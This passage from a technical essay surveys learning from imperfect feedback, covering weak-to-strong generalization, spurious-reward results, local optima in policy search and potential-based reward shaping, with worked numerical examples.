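| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
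| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

The last task, reward modelling, is the closest to learning from a preference oracle and has the weakest results. Its "correct" labels are people's preferences, so a student with a PGR of 100% could still have any bias the raters share.

Burns and colleagues improved the classification results by adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some datasets the term helped little or did harm, and no method they tried worked in every setting. The term is useful when the student's prediction is better than the label, but it would equally reinforce a confident mistake.

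*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to explain such gains, for example how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by training on a supervisor with 70%. Suppose both models are right on 45 of 100 questions, the supervisor alone on 25 and the student alone on 15. At least one is then right on 85 questions, so combining their knowledge could bring the student to 75. If the supervisor were also right on all 60 questions the student gets right, the student would have no correct answers to add.

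### When disagreement with the supervisor is a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under two assumptions the student must do at least as well as its supervisor. In their setting the labels are numerical scores. Let r be the true scoring function, w the supervisor's and s the student's, and let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between two functions. The student picks the function closest to w in the class of functions it can learn. The theorem assumes that r belongs to this class and that the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A linear last layer on top of a fixed network gives a convex class. Then

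d(s, r) ≤ d(w, r) − d(s, w).

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is how far the student remains from the labels it trained on.

The proof is geometric. Because the class is convex, the student could move a small step from s towards r and stay within the class. That step cannot bring it closer to w, since s is already the point in the class closest to w. The angle at s between the directions to r and to w is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from w to r is then at least the sum of the squared distances from w to s and from s to r. Rearranging gives the inequality.

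Suppose the supervisor is the oracle that adds 0.7 to B for its length. One student has a quality feature with values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and can choose only the feature's weight. A weight of 0.4 gives the true rewards, and 0.54 fits the supervisor's scores best. Two other students also have a length feature, which is 1 for B and 0 for A and C. One can give length a weight between 0 and 0.5, and the other can give it any weight.

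| | A | B | C | Error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.163 | – |
| Student with quality only | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.131 |
| Student with limited weight on length | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| Student with any weight on length | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.163 | 0 |

All three students satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The first gives A, the best answer. The second removes 39% of the supervisor's squared error but still gives B, so its regret is 0.4, the same as the supervisor's. The third can express everything the first can, but it copies the supervisor exactly. A student therefore benefits when it can't fit the supervisor's errors, and giving it more features can remove that benefit.

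A large misfit also doesn't prove a gain. The same labels could come from an unbiased oracle if B were really worth 1.1. In that case, the first student's whole misfit would be its own error, and A would be the wrong answer. Only the assumption that the student's class contains the truth rules this out.

Charikar and colleagues relax this assumption by adding error terms that shrink as the class comes closer to the truth and the number of labels grows. They also suggest choosing among supervisors by each one's error minus its misfit, which requires some correct labels to estimate the errors. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. For non-convex classes, it lets the student average k models and obtains a similar bound, with an extra error term that vanishes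 as k grows.

### Wrong labels with correct neighbours

A second theory explains how a student can correct individual labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a student that usually gives the same label to similar examples, which might be paraphrases of each other. If a mislabelled example is similar to many correctly labelled ones, the student can't reproduce the wrong label without also getting some of the others wrong.

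Let α be the share of a class that the supervisor mislabels, which must be below one half. The expansion c measures how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the mislabelled ones. Roughly, any large enough share of the correct examples must have neighbours that make up at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always labels neighbours alike and fits the supervisor's labels well enough, the theorem gives

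student's error ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2).

If α is 10%, c is 1 and the student disagrees with 10% of the labels, its error is at most 5%, which is half the supervisor's. The bound has a further term for students that sometimes label neighbours differently.

In the paper's experiment, the supervisor was a crude rule for labeling film reviews. It called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the opposite was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model. On negative reviews, the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five runs. On positive reviews, the supervisor was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, and the paper's bound predicted that the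 student would correct the supervisor's errors only on negative reviews.

The condition fails when errors fill a whole neighbourhood. A length bias probably causes such errors, since most paraphrases of a long answer are also long and the oracle overrates them all. When there are no correct neighbours, c is zero and the bound allows the student to repeat all of its supervisor's errors. A student whose representation only counts words can also reproduce the rule perfectly, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

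### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

In these experiments, the supervisor labels examples that it did not write. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had weak models write the training answers as well. As expected, imitating those answers made a stronger student worse in their tests. But training on a comparison between two weak answers may still move the student in the right direction.

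The simplest test defined quality as the number of bold section headings. A model that had averaged 5.9 headings per answer was trained on answers with two or three.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The model learned from the comparisons to use more headings, and it went far beyond either example, turning almost every word into a heading. That is a success if more headings are always better. But if the true objective were readability, and the ideal were perhaps six headings, the same labels would produce a terrible policy, because they don't show when to stop adding them.

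The main experiment trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with eight billion parameters, to prefer the answers of one small model to those of an even smaller one. The oracle was the rule that the larger model's answer is better. This rule matched the choices of GPT-4o, a much stronger judge, 80.5% of the time.

| Training data | Preferred model's own average | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
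| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with much stronger models and GPT-4o as judge | – | 63.0 |

Part of the explanation appears only when the scores are separated by task. On a mathematics benchmark, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the student rose from 31.2 to 42.6, so the student was learning from a better model. On instruction following, however, Qwen 3B scored 64.0 and the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6, which it could not have achieved by imitating Qwen 3B.

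A control with another model confirms that the direction of the labels matters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 63.9 to 64.3 when it was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller sibling, and fell to 63.2 when the labels were reversed. The differences are small, but they show that the feedback contains real information. Correct labels did not always help, however. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer the answers of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Geng and colleagues suspect that training lowered the probability of both answers when both were much better than Tülu's own.

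Their theory treats each model as a direction in space, with an accuracy that depends on its angle to the true direction. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of these angles for the student, the preferred teacher and the rejected one. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers, so any error they share cancels out. At first the student improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · (overlap of errors) > 0,

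where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own error. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors barely overlap.

Suppose the student's cosine is 0.7, the preferred teacher's is 0.6 and the rejected teacher's is 0.3, which correspond to accuracies of 74.7%, 70.5% and 59.7%. If all their errors are unrelated, the left side is 0.15 and the student improves, but only to about 75.1%. With further training, the student's direction approaches the difference between the teachers' directions, and its accuracy falls towards 57%. Geng and colleagues also describe a "sweet spot" in the length of training.

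A shared bias can prevent even the first improvement. If the student and the preferred teacher both err only by favouring length, while the rejected teacher errs in an unrelated way, the left side is about −0.25. The student then gets worse from the first step, even though the preferred teacher is better than the rejected one.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A model can also improve after training for reasons that have little to do with the feedback. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

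| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A selected wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, as a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about correctness, and by the earlier analysis of uniform checker errors they should cause no systematic change. Rewarding wrong answers should reduce accuracy. The gains must therefore come from what the model could already do and from how the algorithm changes it. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the random and wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, the alternatives to correct rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

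Training strengthened Qwen's habit of writing out solutions as Python code without running it. Qwen used code in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the increase to 90% would have raised the total by only about 8 points, and using code in every answer would have raised it by less than 12. The habit can therefore explain only part of the 21.4-point gain, unless training also improved the answers within each group.

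In February 2026, Shao and colleagues published a revised version of the paper that attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, a limit on how much GRPO can change a probability in one update. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.1, but a word with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This could amplify whatever the model already tends to do. Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They prove bounds on the clipping bias and conclude that it is not a meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, which does not guarantee better performance. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well.

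Making a model more predictable can help or hurt its accuracy, depending on which answers it already prefers. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly 70% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and always makes the same mistake on a given question when it is wrong. If it switches to always giving its most common answer, its average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%. Its accuracy then stays at 50%, because it gets the first half right every time and the second half wrong every time.

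Another possible explanation for the gains is that the model had memorised test questions. Gupta and Joshi review studies in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen retrieve stored answers. Contamination can't easily explain gains in other model families, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

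The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an earlier account by one of the co-authors on Interconnects, reports a gain of 15.8 points from random rewards rather than 21.4. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores in several such papers with official or standardised evaluations and find discrepancies. These matter because understating the starting score makes the gain look larger. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and others in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made performance worse.

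Later work suggests that a model's response to spurious rewards depends on how far its ability on a given task has developed, not just on its family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained successive checkpoints of a model. Early checkpoints barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones, and in a further stage called mid-training, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. The paper therefore uses random rewards to probe what a model already knows. Random rewards are also a useful control when testing a new feedback source, because a gain that they can match is not evidence that the feedback is good.

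### Errors that are easy to learn

A student that does better than its supervisor may not be approaching the best policy. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Their students trained only briefly on limited data, but when a student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the classification tasks and 5 more in reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

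The students were already copying some errors. Their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating at least a third of the supervisor's errors. Larger students repeated fewer errors, which suggests that a small model's errors are hard for a large one to reproduce. In tests with artificial supervisors, students also generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

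A preference for long answers is much easier to learn than a small model's confusions. Suppose a student starts out 99% confident that the labels reflect only quality, with a 1% chance that they also include a length bonus of 0.7. In the running example, the oracle would prefer A to B 60% of the time under the first hypothesis and 43% under the second. If the second is true, each label multiplies the odds in its favor by about 1.06 on average, so the student considers both equally likely after about 76 labels. More labels then make it almost certain of the length bonus. The student could use this knowledge to correct for the bonus, but training rewards it for predicting the labels, so it learns to apply the bonus itself.

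Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors, because they will probably represent human behaviour well. They add that their student models had already seen human-level work on such tasks in pretraining, so the right concept may have been unusually easy to bring out. Both differences suggest the measured gains are larger than a model would achieve with human supervisors on tasks beyond human ability.

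## Does a policy that no small change improves have to be the best one?

Training usually improves a policy through small changes, keeping those that the feedback favours. Even if the feedback is always correct, the policy can get stuck when the next improvement requires several changes at once. It is then a local optimum, meaning that no small change of a stated kind improves it. A global optimum is a best policy in the whole class. Whether a local optimum is also global depends on what counts as a small change, which situations the learner practises in and which policies it can represent.

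### Two kinds of small change

One kind of small change alters only one decision. The other mixes the policy with a different one, as Kakade and Langford (2002) do in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the mixture follows the other policy with a small probability α and the current policy otherwise.

The following task has two decisions, and the table gives the payoff of each combination.

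| First move | Then choose 0 | Then choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a learner goes left and would choose 0 on either side, so it earns 1. It would earn 0 if it only switched to going right, or if it only switched to choosing 1 on the left. Planning to choose 1 on the right makes no difference, because the learner never goes there. A judge that correctly evaluates each change on its own therefore leaves the learner earning 1, although going right and choosing 1 would earn 2.

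Mixing has the same problem. If the learner mixes in the best policy with probability α, it goes right with probability α and then chooses 1 with probability α. Its expected payoff is 1 − α + 2α², which is 0.92 for α = 0.1 and exceeds 1 only when α is above one half. A small α lowers the payoff because the mixed policy usually chooses 0 after going right and earns nothing.

### From single decisions to whole policies

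The performance difference lemma connects single decisions to the value of a whole policy. Write V^π(s) for the value of following policy π from state s, and Q^π(s, a) for the value of taking action a first and then following π. The advantage of the action is

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Unlike the optimal advantage A\* used earlier, this assumes that the learner carries on with its current policy, which may be poor. If J is the expected value from the start, then for any two policies

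J(π′) − J(π) = expected sum of γᵗ · A^π(sₜ, aₜ) along a run of π′.

To prove this, consider a policy that follows π′ for the first t steps and π afterwards. At t = 0 it is π, and as t grows it approaches π′. Each additional step under π′ changes the value by the discounted advantage of the action at that step, and these changes add up to the difference in value between π′ and π.

In the example, going right has an advantage of −1 for the learner, and choosing 1 there has an advantage of 2. Their sum is 1, the difference between the two policies' payoffs.

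If no action has a positive advantage in any state, every term in the sum is zero or negative for every π′, so π is globally optimal. The learner that goes left does not meet this condition, because choosing 1 on the right has an advantage of 2. But it never visits that state, so making that change alone doesn't affect its payoff from the start. A policy that no single change improves from the start may therefore not be globally optimal.

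The lemma also bounds the regret that a slightly biased judge can cause. Suppose the judge estimates every advantage to within e of its true value and finds none that are positive. Every true advantage is then at most e, so the regret is at most e/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

The judge's assumption about later decisions also matters. In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, the judge expects optimal behaviour after each decision. Such a judge would favour going right immediately because 2 is available there, whereas a judge that expects the learner to continue as before would favour going left. Both are correct about the quantity they estimate, but only the first gets this learner out of its local optimum.

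### Starting somewhere else

The learner can also escape if some of its practice runs start on the right. Choosing 1 there earns a reward of 2 instead of 0, so the learner changes that decision. Going right from the start is now worth 2, so the judge of single changes favours it. The reward from the start never falls during these changes.

A biased oracle can have the same effect while temporarily lowering the true payoff. Suppose it adds 1.5 to the score of any run that goes right. It then scores right-then-0 at 1.5 and left-then-0 at 1, so the learner goes right and its true payoff falls from 1 to 0. From there, switching from 0 to 1 raises the score and brings the true payoff to 2. But if right-then-1 had a true payoff of only 0.5, the same bonus would leave the learner at 0.5, worse than the 1 it started with. Heuristic rewards that encourage exploration rely on the same effect.

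In larger tasks, the learner may almost never reach the states where it could improve. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, a policy that acts at random takes more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Until then, any sensible estimate of the slope is zero, which is accurate about the slope's size but doesn't show which direction would improve the policy.

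Learning can make this worse. In another of their examples, a policy initially spends 20% of its time in a state where it needs to improve. As it learns to stay in the other state, this share falls as low as one in ten million, and progress almost stops. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a chain in which a poor policy is a true local optimum, not just a place where the slope is tiny, again because the starting distribution leaves out important states.

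### When every local optimum is nearly global

Scherrer and Geist (2018), in *Policy Search*, prove that any local optimum comes with a limit on its regret. They assume that the class of policies is convex, so it contains every mixture of any two of its members. A policy is an ε-local optimum if mixing in any other policy from the class raises its average value over the practice starts at an initial rate of at most ε. The theorem then gives

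regret ≤ C/(1 − γ) · (E/(1 − γ) + ε).

C measures coverage. It is the largest value, across all states, of the discounted share of time that the best policy spends in a state divided by the probability that a practice run starts there. The best policy's share of time depends on the starting states that matter when the policy is used, which can differ from those in practice runs.

E measures how rich the class is. Improving a policy's decision in every state separately may produce a policy outside the class, so the class may contain only part of the improvement. For each policy in the class, we average this shortfall over the states the policy visits, and E is the largest of these averages. If the class contains every deterministic policy, E is zero.

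If practice can start in every state, and both E and ε are zero, the regret is zero and every local optimum is global. In the example with left and right, C is infinite if practice always starts at the beginning, because the best policy visits the state on the right but no run starts there. If 10% of runs start in that state, the learner that always chooses 0 is no longer at a local optimum, because choosing 1 on the right would raise its average over the practice runs by 0.2.

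With rewards of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. If C is 10, E is zero and ε is 0.001, the regret is at most 0.1. If C is 1,000 instead, the bound on regret equals the highest possible value, 10, so it guarantees nothing.

Ideally, practice would start from the states that the best policy visits, but nobody knows these in advance. Scherrer and Geist suggest asking an expert which states are likely to matter, or taking states from runs of an existing policy that works acceptably. Their bound compares the learned policy with any other policy, using that other policy's coverage ratio, so starting from a known policy's states supports a guarantee of doing about as well as that policy.

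### Policies that must use one rule in several states

Good coverage is not enough if the policy class is too restricted. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives an example with two states, left and right, where the aim is to minimise cost. Moving between the states costs 2, staying on the left costs 1, and staying on the right is free. The policy can't tell the states apart, so it must choose "right" with the same probability in both. The discount factor is 0.8, and 60% of runs start on the left.

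Always choosing "left" is a local optimum, even though its average cost is 5.4 and always choosing "right" averages only 1.2. Starting in the left state, the always-left policy costs 5. Moving right once costs 2 and returning costs another 2, which raises the total to 6.8. In the right state, staying once would save 1.2, but the policy spends only 8% of its discounted time there.

The policy class cannot express this saving on its own, because changing the action on the right also changes it on the left. The shortfall at this policy is only 0.08 × 1.2, or about 0.1. Since C is 2.2 here and 1/(1 − γ)² is 25, Scherrer and Geist's argument allows a loss of up to about 5.3, and the actual loss is 4.2. A large improvement can therefore remain even when the gap in what the class can express is small.

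DeWeese and Qu attribute the problem to how standard methods compute the slope. When a policy chooses a new action with a tiny probability α at each step, runs that contain that action m times have a probability of at most αᵐ. The slope at α = 0 therefore reflects only runs with a single new action. To fix this, they draw a deterministic rule and follow it for k steps. In the example, moving right and staying there for three steps before going back costs 5.07, slightly more than the 5 for staying on the left. Staying there for four steps costs 4.46, so following the rule for longer reveals the gain.

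They prove that the gap between this method's result and the best deterministic policy in the class shrinks exponentially as k grows. Training must be able to represent every probability distribution over the class's deterministic policies. With just two actions and 20 distinguishable situations, there can be about a million deterministic policies, and the guarantee is stated in terms of the number of updates, not the computation each one requires.

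Changing the practice starts can also make the learned policy worse when it must make the same choice in several states. Suppose the learner in the first example must make the same second choice on both sides, and right-then-1 pays 0.9 instead of 2. If 60% of practice runs start on the right, choosing 0 averages 0.4 and choosing 1 averages 0.54. The learner switches to 1 and then to going right, and its payoff from the real start falls from 1 to 0.9. Kakade and Langford warn that the best policy in a restricted class for the practice starts can be poor for the real ones.

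### Improving on a poor reference policy

Developers often have an existing policy that can guide the learner, though it may be bad. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, developed an algorithm called LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search) for this case. It was designed for tasks such as labelling the words of a sentence one at a time, where the loss depends on the finished result. For each training example and each decision in it, LOLS does the following:

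1. The learned policy makes all the decisions up to the one being tested.
2. The algorithm tries every available action at that point.
3. The reference policy completes the run with probability β, and otherwise the learned policy does.
4. Each action gets a cost, which is its final loss minus the lowest final loss among the actions.

After testing every decision in the example, the algorithm updates the policy to favour low-cost actions. When training ends, it returns a policy picked at random from all the rounds.

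The learned policy acts first so that training covers the states it will meet in use, including those that follow from its own mistakes. If the reference policy acted first, the learner might never practise recovering from an error. If the reference policy always finished the run, each action would be scored by how well the reference could continue from it, which can mislead a learner that continues differently. But if the learned policy always finished, the reference would have no influence.

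Even a reference policy that performs badly can get the learner out of a local optimum. Suppose that in the task with left and right, the reference goes left and always chooses 1, which earns nothing. With β = 0.5, going left earns 1 when the learned policy finishes and 0 when the reference does, for an average of 0.5. Going right earns 0 when the learned policy finishes and 2 when the reference does, for an average of 1. The learner therefore goes right, practises there and discovers that choosing 1 earns 2.

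LOLS does not guarantee an escape in general. Its theorem limits a combination of two kinds of regret:

β · (loss above the reference) + (1 − β) · (gains missed from single changes) ≤ T · δ.

T is the number of decisions in a run, and δ is the remaining training error. "Gains missed" is the sum, over the T decisions, of what the learner could gain by changing its rule for that decision alone. This sum is never negative, but the loss above the reference is negative if the learner does better than the reference.

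Suppose β = 0.5 and Tδ = 0.02. If the learner matches the reference, the missed gains are at most 0.04, so it is close to a local optimum. If its loss is 0.3 below the reference's, the missed gains can be as large as 0.34. With a poor reference, the learner may be far from a local optimum, but only if it has improved a lot on the reference. Even unlimited data may not bring δ to zero, because the learner trains on losses averaged over two ways of finishing the run and cannot choose the best action for each separately.

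Chang and colleagues tested the algorithm on finding the grammatical structure of sentences. The table shows the percentage of words linked to the correct parent word. The learned policy made the earlier decisions in every case. The bad reference chose an arbitrary legal action each time.

| Who completes the run | Optimal reference | Suboptimal reference | Bad reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
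| Either, with equal probability | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learned policy | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

Mixing the two barely lowers the score when the reference is optimal, and raises it by 13.6 points over the reference alone when the reference is bad. The experiment shows that a learner can tolerate bad guidance about how to continue. But it does not test a biased judge of the result, because the final score always came from correct grammatical structures.

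### The long way to a local optimum

Even reaching a local optimum can take an extremely long time. Chang and colleagues consider policies that choose 0 or 1 at each of T steps based only on the step number, so each policy is a string of T bits. The learner knows the exact loss of every policy that differs from its own in one bit and moves to the best of them.

With three steps, they construct a loss that makes the learner follow the path 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. Each policy is better than the one before. The learner cannot take a shortcut, because a policy's only neighbours on the path are the ones immediately before and after it, and all policies off the path have the highest possible loss. Finding the longest path of this kind is called the snake-in-the-box problem. The length of that path grows in proportion to 2^T, where T is the number of decisions, and 2^T is about a billion when T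 is 30.

Every judgement the learner receives in this construction is correct. It takes so long because it compares only neighbouring policies. A single comparison of the first policy with the last would have shown that the last is better. This is a worst-case result, and the construction does not apply if the loss is the number of wrong decisions. Correcting any wrong decision then lowers the loss, so the learner needs at most T updates.

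### Comparisons between near and distant policies

An oracle can be right about every pair of runs that differ in one decision and still be wrong about runs that differ in two. Suppose it overrates left-then-0 by 1.5, scoring it at 2.5, and correctly scores right-then-1 at 2 and the other two runs at 0. All its one-decision comparisons are correct, but it wrongly prefers left-then-0 to right-then-1. The one-decision comparisons cannot reveal this mistake, because they would all be the same if the true rewards were 2 for left-then-0 and 1 for right-then-1.

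The earlier oracle, which adds 1.5 for going right, makes the opposite mistake. It misranks the neighbours left-then-0 and right-then-0 but correctly prefers right-then-1 to left-then-0.

If a series of small changes leads from one policy to another and each change is an improvement, correct comparisons at each step show that the last policy is better than the first. An oracle without cycles in its preferences would then also compare the first and last policies correctly. This argument does not apply when every route between two policies passes through worse ones.

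The type of error also matters. A length bonus largely cancels out when two answers are about equally long, so the oracle may judge small edits accurately but still misjudge comparisons between short and long answers. Errors that do not cancel can have the opposite effect. By the earlier margin argument, errors of up to 0.1 per score cannot reverse the order of two policies whose values differ by more than 0.2, but they can easily reverse the order of a policy and a slightly changed copy, whose values may differ by only 0.001. High accuracy on similar pairs is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy on very different pairs, and vice versa.

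Even a correct local judgement justifies only a limited change to the policy. Kakade and Langford define the policy advantage as the average advantage of another policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits. Suppose this is 0.1, with rewards and values on a scale from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9. Their theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.00125 if the learner mixes in the other policy with probability 0.0025. A complete switch could make the policy worse, because it would lead to states that the average did not include.

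### Fresh comparisons during training

A learner with a fixed set of comparisons sees only answers from an earlier policy. In on-policy training, the oracle compares answers from the current policy, so the data change as the learner improves. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this for direct preference optimisation in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. If each batch is large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the best one for the penalised objective. The updated policy's answers then provide better information about that best policy, and the next batch reduces the error further.

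C measures how much more the relevant features of the answers vary under the target than under the sampling policy, in the worst case within a distance R of the target. To reduce the error in the policy's parameters to ε, a learner with fixed data needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. An on-policy learner needs the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε), leaving out constants and further logarithms. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3,900 comparisons instead of 100,000. Both learners need roughly C comparisons before they can make reliable progress, so on-policy training does not solve the problem of a starting policy that almost never gives the right kind of answer.

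Kim and colleagues use a simple class of policies for which the training loss has a single minimum, so local optima do not affect this result. They also assume that the class contains the target. On-policy data help here by reducing the effect of noise.

The guarantee does not cover a biased oracle. Kim and colleagues assume an exact oracle, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward, and note that the policy would otherwise converge to the oracle's own preferences. With the oracle that adds 0.7 to B for its length, fresh data would only make the learner settle on B sooner. Their related method for copying a reward model's scores has an error bound that explicitly includes the reward model's own error, which more rounds do not reduce.

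The experiments show the expected benefit of fresh data. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on labels from a reward model and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on an automatic benchmark. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 32.0% to 45.4% in three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed data. A different model judged the benchmark, so it is less likely that the policy had merely exploited the reward model. But neither model measures the true objective, so the experiment can't show how much of the reward model's bias the policy had absorbed.

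### Can developers tell whether training is stuck?

The Sign-SZPO algorithm guarantees only a small slope when progress stops, and a small slope does not show that the policy is good. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that the slope can be small because the policy is nearly optimal or because it rarely visits better states. In the paper's hard case, the higher derivatives are small too, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions can still get stuck.

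Finding a single better policy proves that the current one is not globally optimal. In the task with left and right, one test run that goes right and chooses 1 would be enough. Failing to find a better policy does not prove that the current one is near-optimal. By the performance difference lemma, that proof requires an upper bound on the current policy's advantages in every state that the best policy visits, and developers usually don't know which states those are.

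The question also matters for some proposed safety methods for overseeing AI systems. The proofs for these methods describe a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which no participant gains by changing strategy alone, so they apply only if training has come close enough to convergence. In this context, *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether learning theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum of its training loss. Steady improvement does not show that training is near convergence, because a learner on Chang and colleagues' long path improves with every update and may still have exponentially many updates left.

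## Can a biased heuristic reward speed up learning without changing where it ends?

A learner may receive the true reward only rarely or late. A robot might get one point when it opens a cabinet and nothing for the movements before that, so it can practise for a long time before it receives any reward. Developers often add a heuristic reward, such as a bonus for progress, which the learner receives at every step but which may partly favour the wrong behaviour. Whether this bias affects the final policy depends on how the learner uses the heuristic reward.

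### When circling beats finishing

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

Klassen (2016) gives a smaller example in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Four positions lie in a row, followed by the goal. Each step between positions has a reward of −1, the final step to the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight from the first position to the goal gives a total of 97. If developers add 3 for each forward step between positions, the direct route gives 106, but a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1. The agent can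 repeat these two steps indefinitely, so it always gains by delaying the finish.

With discounting, the same bonus may be harmless. If γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and finishing is worth about 103, so the agent finishes. If γ = 0.999, going back and forth is worth about 501 and finishing about 106, so the agent never finishes.

### Taking the bonus back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) solve this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number but is usually a guess at how promising the state is. At each step, the learner receives the true reward plus

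F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now subtracts an extra 3. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 in total, as it does under the true reward.

The same cancellation happens over any run. After T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

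Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run continues forever, the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero. If the task ends, developers can set the potential of the final state to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, so for every policy π

shaped value from s = V^π(s) − Φ(s).

From a given start state, the potential lowers every policy's return by the same amount. The differences between policies, their order and their regret therefore stay the same, however bad the potential is.

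The guarantee can fail if the final potential is not set to zero. In the earlier choice between 0.5 now and 1 at the next step, with γ = 0.9, suppose the final potential is 5. Before subtracting the starting potential, ending now is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, while waiting is worth 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.95. The agent therefore stops early, although waiting is worth 0.4 more under the true reward.

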